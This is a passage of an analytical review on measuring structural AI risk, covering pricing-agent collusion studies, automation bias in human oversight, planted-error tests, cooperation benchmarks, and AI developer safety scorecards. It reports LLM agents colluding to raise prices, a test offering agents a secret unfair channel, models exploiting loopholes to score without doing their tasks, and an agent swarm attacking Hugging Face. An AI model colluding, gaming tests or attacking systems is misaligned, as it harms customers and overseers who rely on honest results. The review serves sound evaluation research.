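The last group in the fishery table takes 8 tons per agent even though 10 would be sustainable. If a ton sells for $3,000 when the monthly catch is 50 tons and for $4,000 when it is 40, catching less raises the group's income from $150,000 to $160,000 a month, while its customers pay a third more per ton and get less fish. This cartel would score perfectly on GovSim's measures of survival and equality. Its efficiency of 80% would look like caution, which Piatti and colleagues observed in one model that argued for needlessly low limits.

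In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents set prices for competing sellers. Two agents told to maximise long-run profit ended up charging 22% more than the competitive price, although they were not told to collude. Two short-sighted agents charged roughly the competitive price. Patience, which helps agents preserve the fishery, therefore raised prices for customers in this experiment.

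Differences between the sellers weakened this effect. A patient agent paired with a short-sighted one charged 10% above the competitive level, and the markup was 7% when one agent had less market data than the other. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely lowered prices, which stayed 21% above the competitive level because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Adding sellers had no steady effect at first, but the markup fell from 36% with three patient agents to 11% with four and 3% with five.

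Small changes in wording also matter. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts in an earlier pricing experiment, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other pointed out that lower prices can increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices.

A test for collusion has to measure what others lose. A test that scored only teamwork would have given a high score to the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. *Colosseum* (2026) measures this loss partly through regret, which is how far a result falls short of the best the whole group could have achieved, in tasks such as allocating hospital transfers. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offers agents a secret channel, tells them that using it would be unfair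 to the other players, and records whether they accept.

It is not always obvious who should count as an outsider. In one scenario of the Concordia contest, a competition to build cooperative agents, workers can strike against their boss. The strike benefits the workers and harms the boss, yet the organisers count it as cooperation, and many people would agree. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), where to draw the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation remains an open problem. Until it is solved, researchers can compute a cooperation score but cannot say whether a higher score is good.

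### People who check AI's work

Human oversight is supposed to catch failures in such systems. Its best-studied weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

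The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

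This is strong evidence that bad advice can override professional judgement, but the size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals. Users would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time, but they might trust one that was wrong 1% of the time more than they should, which could make its rare errors even harder to catch.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explaining an AI's decision to people does not consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes makes them trust wrong recommendations more. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. If AI takes on work that is harder for overseers to verify, as it is doing in AI research, oversight could weaken even if the overseers stay just as diligent.

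*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that looked for automation bias in real consultations. It compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report on a patient with those of doctors who had not, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. That seems too strong, because if the reports were mostly correct, doctors who copied them would have written much the same notes as doctors who worked alone. The trial does suggest that the chatbot did not change practice dramatically, but testing whether doctors would catch its mistakes requires cases in which it was wrong.

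A few such cases have arisen by accident in the courts. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an appeal in which a lawyer had unknowingly filed citations to non-existent cases and the trial court, also failing to notice, had relied on them in its order.

### What planted errors miss

Planted errors do not depend on such accidents, but according to the reply to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, they mainly reveal expected failures and miss institutional incentives. Two recent experiments, both using AI systems as reviewers, help show how much these objections matter.

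For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would not have revealed this weakness. In one set of AI-written clinical summaries that *Flow-by-Flow* cites, omissions were more than twice as common as invented content (3.45% of cases against 1.47%). Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. He also did not count false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence could have scored very well.

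The experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the objection about incentives a number. An AI reviewer checked drafts containing figures from company accounts. Its instructions put the cost of looking up one line at 3 minutes and the cost of missing an error at 10 hours. Looking up all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so a full check is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above

27 / 600 = 4.5%

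With an error rate of 2%, skipping the check loses 12 minutes on average and saves 27. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, but the same arithmetic applies to an office deciding how much employee time to spend on review.

If customers bear 8 of the 10 hours' worth of damage, the company loses only 2 hours, or 120 minutes, per missed error, and a full check is worthwhile for the company only when the error rate exceeds 22.5%. Its reviewers would approve most drafts without reading them because their employer had given them no time to do so. A planted-error test would show that reviewers missed errors but not why, and training them to concentrate harder would not help. Making the company liable for the damage to customers would bring the threshold back to 4.5%.

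Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. If 1% of an AI's recommendations are wrong and planted errors raise the share to 5%, reviewers see errors five times as often as usual and may become more alert. Reviewers who know about the tests have another reason to be careful. The catch rate in a test may therefore be higher than in ordinary work.

### From a laboratory score to the risk

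A better test score indicates lower structural risk only if agents behave in the world as they do in the test. Even small differences in the test can change how agents behave. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of prisoner's dilemma decisions when it was shown one past round and in 25% when it was shown 80, although several other models cooperated at every length. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three more advanced models averaged a cooperation score of 91 with generous partners and 18 with exploitative ones.

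*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 25 teams built agents and practised on public scenarios. The organisers then scored the agents on hidden scenarios with unfamiliar partners. In some runs, copies of a team's agent made up most of the group, and in others the agent was in the minority. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), the average was 0.43, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline. Several teams said that their agents had done much better in practice, which suggests that the teams had tuned them to the public scenarios. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, so the scores are out of date. The gap between practice and test results is still relevant, because the hidden scenarios were only variations on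 the public ones, and real institutions differ from them far more.

Cooperative behaviour would also have to survive competition. Tewolde and colleagues ran a simulation in which models that earned more points became more common. Without an added rule, the more cooperative models disappeared. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, the average score rose to almost 1. This is encouraging for people who design institutions, but the simulation enforced every contract perfectly and at no cost. Rival states have no such enforcer, and neither do companies that aren't subject to the same laws.

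These games also typically have only two to five players and a fixed set of moves. Borah notes that the king experiment left out communication, punishment and coalitions, which real communities often use to protect shared resources. Most importantly, the behaviour in the game would have to be a major cause of the catastrophe in question. Preventing AI agents from overfishing a simulated lake lowers the risk of an AI race only if the same failure causes both, and no experiment has shown that it does.

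The pricing experiments come closest to being checked against real-world data. Keppo and colleagues cite a field study by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. This fits the laboratory finding that pairing different kinds of algorithm disrupts collusion. Companies had not used language models to set prices for long enough to provide data on them, so the field study supports the general pattern but not the scores of particular models. The comparison also concerns overcharging, which is far less serious than a catastrophe.

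Nobody appears to have tested whether scores on any of these benchmarks predict harm outside the laboratory. For pricing, researchers could score a dozen agents before companies adopt them, publish the predicted ranking, and compare it with the companies' profit margins a year later. For oversight, they could measure how many planted errors each of 50 hospital departments catches, then have independent auditors count the real errors that reached patients. If departments with high catch rates let through as many real errors as the others, the test would be a poor guide to oversight even in the setting it was built for.

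## Scorecards of AI developers: how they are built and what they report

Scorecards rate the companies that build AI systems, whereas games and planted errors test the systems and the people who check the systems' work. The raters rely heavily on what companies publish, especially their safety frameworks, which are the companies' own policies for what safeguards each dangerous capability triggers.

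### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies because competition may reward profits over safety.

Risk assessment (six indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, both by the company and by outsiders. Current harms (nine) covers safety benchmark scores and matters such as user privacy, responses to serious incidents and military work. Safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance and accountability have four indicators each. Information sharing has ten, including publishing the instructions that steer a chatbot and lobbying on safety laws.

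The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026, including research papers, policy documents and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Seven volunteer reviewers then graded the companies. The reviewers included machine learning professors, such as Stuart Russell, and governance experts, such as Robert Trager.

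Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave a company one letter for a whole domain and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. Each letter converts to a number, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. If three reviewers gave a company's governance a B (3.0), a C+ (2.3) and a C (2.0), its governance score would be the average, 2.43. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

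Because the domains count equally, an indicator usually matters more in a domain with few indicators. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four on safety frameworks would contribute about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing about 1.7%.

Two of the ten indicators on information sharing favour companies that cooperate with the institute or share its aims. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The institute lists that statement among its own projects.

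### Results in July 2026

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
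| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute appears to round scores down to the next letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but its grade is a C+. By the same rule, OpenAI's 2.28 is a C. The table and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both list a C, but one passage of the institute's report lists a C+.

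In the previous edition, OpenAI scored 2.31 and did get a C+. Its lower grade therefore comes from a drop of 0.03 points. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them changed a single B- to a C, OpenAI's overall score would fall by about as much:

0.7 / (4 × 6) ≈ 0.03

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. The 0.69-point gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is much harder to attribute to one reviewer's judgement than a smaller gap would be.

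The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores, though Z.ai is only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Answering earns some credit directly and gives reviewers more evidence to reward. More careful companies may also be more willing to answer. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but not for this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

The reviewers found gaps even among the leaders. No company had tested the models in question with human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much an AI system increases people's ability to cause harm. Almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it indicated that testers finished only after its staff had used the model widely for some time. That delay matters more as companies hand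 more of their AI research to the models.

Grades for safety frameworks can depend on more than the quality of a published document. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no framework. DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. xAI has published a framework but received a D because it has not given anyone at the company defined authority to act when a model crosses a threshold.

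### The existential safety grades

No company received more than a D+ for existential safety, and six of the nine received an F. The institute's summary of findings lists the highest grade as C-, which does not match its table. The four indicators are a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring and control of models in internal use, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers.

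The reviewers said that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit safety strategy. These three companies scored higher than the others only because they had done more research and given outside researchers more support. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another argued that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could not be the main safeguard, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

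Every score below 0.7 gets an F, so the six Fs could hide real differences. A company could also improve from 0.1 to 0.6 and still get an F.

In Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), the press release for the previous edition, Russell asked for proof that companies could reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. None of the 37 indicators is a probability of this kind, so a company could improve its grade without providing that proof.

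The index covers only part of structural risk. Some indicators concern incentives, such as whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. But none measures how intensely the companies compete with one another, or how much influence people keep over institutions that adopt AI. The institute acknowledges that its "current harms" domain leaves out concentration of power and erosion of users' cognitive independence, both of which are hard to quantify or attribute to one company.

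### Four editions since 2024

The Future of Life Institute's website dates the first edition of its AI Safety Index to November 2024. That edition covered six companies in six domains, with a panel of seven reviewers. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) covered seven companies. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) added Alibaba Cloud and had 35 indicators.

The Summer 2026 edition kept those 35 and added two to the current harms domain, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use of AI. The institute added Mistral to the list of companies, partly because it wanted at least one from Europe. Trager was a new reviewer, but most of the panel stayed the same. The Winter 2025 edition came out on 2 December 2025, but no Winter 2026 edition appeared to be available in early December 2026.

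| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | 0.33 |

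The average score of all rated companies fell from 1.56 in Winter 2025 to 1.27 in Summer 2026. Part of this fall comes from adding Mistral, because the eight companies rated in both editions averaged 1.39 in Summer 2026. The seven companies rated in all three editions averaged 1.40 in Summer 2025, 1.64 in Winter 2025 and 1.47 in Summer 2026, a slight improvement over the full year.

A company's grade can also fall because reviewers expect more of it. Anthropic and OpenAI each dropped from a B to a C+ in risk assessment between the last two editions, although the indicators in that domain stayed the same and the institute reports that the leading companies maintained their documented testing. Reviewers may have become stricter as the models became more capable. The institute asks them to apply absolute standards, but a standard such as adequate testing can require more when there is more to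 test for.

A grade can also rise while part of what it covers gets worse. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C in Summer 2025 to C+ and then B-, although the reviewers in the last edition criticised the company for weakening its pledge to pause development. They also judged its framework the most detailed of the nine, with clearer definitions and more outside review. A single letter for the domain does not show how they weighed the weaker pledge against these strengths.

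The existential safety grades of the three leading companies improved slightly over the same period. Anthropic received a D in both 2025 editions and then a D+. OpenAI rose from an F to a D and then a D+, and Google DeepMind rose from a D- to a D and stayed there. Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek received an F every time.

### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, looks at a much narrower range of evidence in more detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They used 65 criteria from a risk management scheme that combines practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power with newer ones from AI.

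The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. One criterion is whether a company has stated the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as a maximum number of deaths from biological weapons. A company scores 0% if its framework never mentions the subject, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something.

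One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked whether the scores were consistent across companies. Unlike the institute, Stelling and colleagues publish a reason and supporting quotations for every score, so a reader who disagrees with a score can replace it and recalculate the total.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which makes G42's result less independent than the others.

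A company that matched the highest score any company received on each criterion would score 51% overall. It would score 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis. Companies could therefore improve their governance considerably by copying one another, but they would learn little about deciding how much risk is acceptable, since every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Nearly all scored close to zero on looking for unfamiliar kinds of risk.

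One finding is that several companies measure the risk of their models relative to what competitors have already released. This matters for structural risk because if one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs too, and the process can repeat without any company breaking its own framework.

SaferAI's earlier results are not a suitable baseline for these, because its first rating system used a different scale and drew on all of a company's public documents. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post about that system, describes a scale out of 5. A score above 4 would count as strong, and every company fell far short of that. By July 2025, SaferAI was using 65 criteria and percentage scores, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their method fixed. Their paper covers Anthropic's framework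 of May 2025, so it does not reflect the major revision of February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Transparency and other ratings

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models has rated developers' transparency since 2023. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The index doesn't measure safety, since a company can score well by revealing that it takes few precautions.

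*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40, down from 58 in the previous edition. IBM scored 95, Mistral 18 and the image-generator company Midjourney 14, according to AIgazine's *IBM Hits 95 on AI Transparency Index While Industry Average Drops*. Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had settled all the scores, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

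Stanford announced the results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change in behaviour, however, because the team changed some indicators, made others stricter and rated four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. If the four newcomers averaged 20, the other nine would average

(13 × 40 − 4 × 20) / 9 ≈ 49

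so half of the 18-point fall would come from the choice of companies. Some of the rest would come from the stricter indicators. Applying the old indicators to the companies in both editions would give a better estimate of how much their openness had changed.

AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, rates what companies do to avert catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Stelling and colleagues report that the site gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025, so its scores do not reflect Meta's later changes or Anthropic's new framework. His other site, AI Safety Claims, examines companies' claims about the safety of their models.

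The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge graded companies' policies against 42 practices from a British government document. Fifteen researchers took part. No company met more than 82% of the practices. The centre published its spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own scores and see how the totals changed.

Stelling and colleagues also mention two proposed academic grading frameworks. One has seven criteria with grades from A to F, and the other has nine broad criteria such as clarity and robustness. Neither paper applied its criteria to any company. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies without scoring them, which avoids the problem of choosing weights but leaves readers to decide which policies are better.

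| Rater | What they rate | Evidence | Scoring rule | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine companies | Public material up to June 2026 and a survey that five companies answered | Reviewers grade each domain, and the six domain scores count equally | 2.66 (Anthropic) to 0.33 (Mistral), July 2026 |
| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety frameworks of 12 companies | The frameworks alone | 65 weighted criteria, each from 0% to 100% | 34% (Anthropic) to 8% (Cohere), before the July 2026 update |
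| Stanford CRFM | Transparency of 13 developers | Companies' disclosures | 100 indicators | Average of 40, December 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Companies' work to avert catastrophic risks | Model cards, safety research and other material | Percentage | 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta, last updated September 2025 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Companies' safety policies | Companies' policies | 42 practices from a government document | No company above 82% |

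The levels in the last column are not comparable. The highest score in the Leverhulme Centre's grading was 82%, measured against a government's list of emerging practices for AI. The highest in SaferAI's was 34%, measured against industries with decades of experience in managing risk. Neither percentage shows how much catastrophic risk a company has removed.

### How much the ratings share

Five companies appear in both SaferAI's paper and the Summer 2026 index. Both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last among the five, and differ only on whether Google DeepMind or Meta comes third. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be because the two groups did not work independently.

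The scorecards share some sources. For its safety frameworks domain, the institute uses indicators and evidence from SaferAI, though its own reviewers decide the grades. For existential safety, it uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' research and adds later publications and companies that the site does not cover. An omission in either source could therefore affect two scorecards. The institute's current harms domain also uses benchmarks from the Stanford centre behind the transparency index, but these measure how models behave rather than how much companies disclose.

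The overlap with SaferAI does not explain the whole ranking. The five companies stay in the same order if one leaves out the safety frameworks domain and averages the published letter grades for the other five domains. Their order in the index therefore also reflects their testing, governance and disclosure.

The scorecards also disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues say that Meta makes more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's framework leaves more to the company's discretion. The institute and AI Lab Watch also count research and other practices, in which Google DeepMind is stronger. But even on safety frameworks alone, the institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind slightly ahead, with a C against Meta's C-. They had newer versions of the documents and chose their own weights, so either could explain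 the difference.

Raters would depend on many of the same company documents even if they shared no files. The institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and SaferAI takes each framework at face value. Both could miss a safeguard that a company keeps secret or give credit for one that it has described but not put in place.

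## Whether developer scorecards measure risk or change conduct

Scorecards could help with structural risk if their grades tracked how dangerous each company's conduct is, or if publishing the grades made companies more careful. Either could be true without the other, so even a crude measure might push companies to improve.

### What the grades leave out

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies on company disclosures that the institute cannot verify, so reviewers cannot easily tell poor safeguards from poor disclosure. The institute also warns that the index may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on documented practices.

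The index cannot assess some practices, including how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, reports that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on a five-level RAND scale. That may be enough against ordinary criminals but not against skilled government hackers. These companies have the two highest scores in the index. The omission matters for a race between developers because a rival that stole the weights could catch up at once, however careful the original developer had been.

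Whistleblowing illustrates the gap between a company's documents and its culture. The reviewers thought Meta's policy reasonable in quality but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies. The reviewers knew about these cases only because employees, journalists or courts had made them public, and a company that silenced its staff completely would leave no such record.

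Outside audits could make companies' claims easier to trust. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These audits would help scorecards only if the findings became public.

### How much the weights matter

Anthropic's six domain grades in Summer 2026 were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. On the institute's scale, their average is

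(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66 because the institute averages the domain scores before rounding them to letters. Suppose instead that existential safety, where Anthropic received its D+, counted for half of the total and the other five domains shared the rest equally:

0.5 × 1.3 + 0.1 × (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 3.0 + 3.3) = 2.05

Anthropic's overall grade would fall from a C+ to a C. If the institute rounds down, as it appears to, the unrounded scores would give between 2.12 and 2.28, which is still a C. Readers who care mainly about catastrophe have good reason to prefer these weights, and the evidence doesn't show that equal weights are more correct.

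Changing the weights affects the ranking much less than it affects the grades. If existential safety made up half the total, OpenAI would score 1.78 and Google DeepMind 1.57, based on their letter grades, so the top three would stay in the same order. Anthropic leads every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI leads, so OpenAI could come first only if risk assessment counted for far more than it does now.

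Any weighted average also lets a strength in one domain offset a weakness in another. That is odd in a measure of catastrophic risk, since publishing a chatbot's instructions doesn't make up for having no plan to control a dangerous system. If each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would receive a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F.

### Whether raters agree

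The institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, but its report mentions one disagreement. On governance at the lower-ranked companies, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Even close agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems because, as Axios points out, several of the reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI.

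Researchers have studied rater agreement in more depth for ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. According to MIT Sloan, an early version of *Aggregate Confusion*, the best-known study, found an average correlation of 0.61 between five agencies' ratings. This means one agency's ratings account for only about 37% of the variation in another's (0.61² ≈ 0.37). A later summary of the paper gives a range of 0.38 to 0.71 and says that investors would struggle to tell leading firms from average ones.

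Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2019) traced 56% of the divergence between agencies' ratings to differences in how they measured the same attribute and 38% to differences in which attributes they included. Differences in weights accounted for only 6%. If AI scorecards are similar, arguing about the weight of existential safety matters less than checking how reviewers get from documents to a grade such as a D+.

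Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall view of a firm influenced its scores on specific categories. The index is open to the same halo effect because reviewers know which company they are grading. Anthropic may lead five domains because it performs better in each, or partly because a good reputation in one domain raises its scores in others. The institute could investigate this by having two panels grade the same evidence independently, with each reviewer in one panel grading only a single domain.

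AI scorecards only partly agree with one another. Stanford's transparency index and the information sharing domain of the AI Safety Index both rank Anthropic above OpenAI and put xAI and Mistral near the bottom. But the transparency index places DeepSeek in the same middle group as Anthropic and Google, while the AI Safety Index's reviewers gave DeepSeek a D- for information sharing.

Comparing index scores with how the models behave is a stricter test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks from the startup Gray Swan, one of which measures how often a model exploits loopholes to score well without completing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's best models 4.1%, which fits their index scores. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time, more than xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%, although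 Google DeepMind scores three times as high as xAI in the index.

Google's newer Gemini 4 models then did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the content they process. A company can therefore be among the worst and the best, depending on the model and the test. These results support eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), which treats the grades as more useful for judging how a supplier is governed than for ranking products. They do not refute the index, which rates companies' practices and stopped collecting evidence in June.

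More data may not settle such disagreements. Lenders can eventually compare credit ratings with defaults. In a summary of *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because they have no single measurable outcome like default. Ratings of catastrophic risk also lack such an outcome.

### Why a grade can change when conduct does not

The Summer 2026 edition differed from the previous one in its indicators, its reviewers and the companies that answered its survey. Any one of these differences could change a grade.

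Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D- when the institute added two new indicators to that domain, and a reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. The indicator on serious incidents may have given such cases more weight. However, Cumming attributed lower current harms scores in the previous edition largely to incidents involving ChatGPT, so reviewers were already considering incidents. Reviewers would have to grade the domain both with and without the new indicators to isolate their effect.

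The panel shrank from eight reviewers to seven when Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left and Robert Trager joined. Each reviewer grades only some domains, so one replacement can have a large effect on a domain's score. If four reviewers grade a domain and a newcomer grades one full letter lower than the reviewer they replace, the domain score drops by 0.25, most of the difference between a B and a B-.

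Meta answered the survey in 2026 after skipping the previous one, while xAI answered the previous one and skipped the 2026 survey. Meta's grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+, and xAI's fell from C to D. Based on the letter grades, this domain accounts for about 0.10 of Meta's overall gain of 0.22 and 0.17 of xAI's overall loss of 0.52. Disclosure therefore accounts for a substantial part of each change, but not all of it. Reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to risk had shifted after a change of leadership.

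Small reporting errors can add to the confusion. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in the table but a C+ in the text. Someone comparing only letter grades would conclude from the table that the company had got worse since the previous edition, but from the text that it had not. Another passage refers to eight companies but names nine.

### Whether AI companies respond to ratings

The best evidence that ratings change what AI companies do comes from Stanford's transparency index. In 2024, its team asked companies to report on their own practices, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Every company that had also been assessed in the earlier round disclosed something new. Companies would hardly have submitted these reports without the index, so the index caused the disclosures.

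The effect, however, was on disclosure, and some of the disclosures were modest. Several companies, for example, clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data. Disclosure also did not always last. AI21 Labs reported its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic, which answers the Future of Life Institute's survey, did not prepare a report for Stanford's 2025 edition, so the Stanford team had to collect the company's information by hand.

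Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 index. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, ratings could help establish a minimum standard without making companies compete for the top score. The companies may also score alike because they get similar legal advice and protect similar trade secrets, and fear of embarrassment does not seem to have motivated every company at the bottom. Mistral's score fell by 37 points in a year, although stricter indicators probably account for some of that.

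The evidence for the AI Safety Index is weaker. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that participation showed companies cared. Five of eight companies answered in 2025 and five of nine in 2026, so participation did not grow between those editions. Answering the survey also doesn't show that a company is building AI more safely.

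Whistleblowing policies are a more substantial change. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic had promised to publish its policy soon, and by the next edition of the institute's index, it had. The index may have prompted or hastened this. But California, New York and Illinois had safety laws in force or on the way, and Anthropic may have planned to publish anyway. Even the leading companies' policies scored at or near zero on parts of how reports are handled, such as standards for investigating them.

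Companies published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so the law, rather than the scorecards, may have prompted them. Over the same period, four of the leading companies weakened their pledges to pause. Reputational pressure did not prevent this, though it is impossible to know how far they would have gone without it.

A rater could test its influence by experiment. Stelling and colleagues already write suggestions on every criterion for every company they rate. In a future edition, they could send every company the suggestions for a random half of the criteria and withhold the rest for a year. If scores improved more on the half with suggestions, the suggestions would have caused the difference. The scores would only show a change in documents, so auditors would have to check whether practice had changed too.

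### What restaurant grades did

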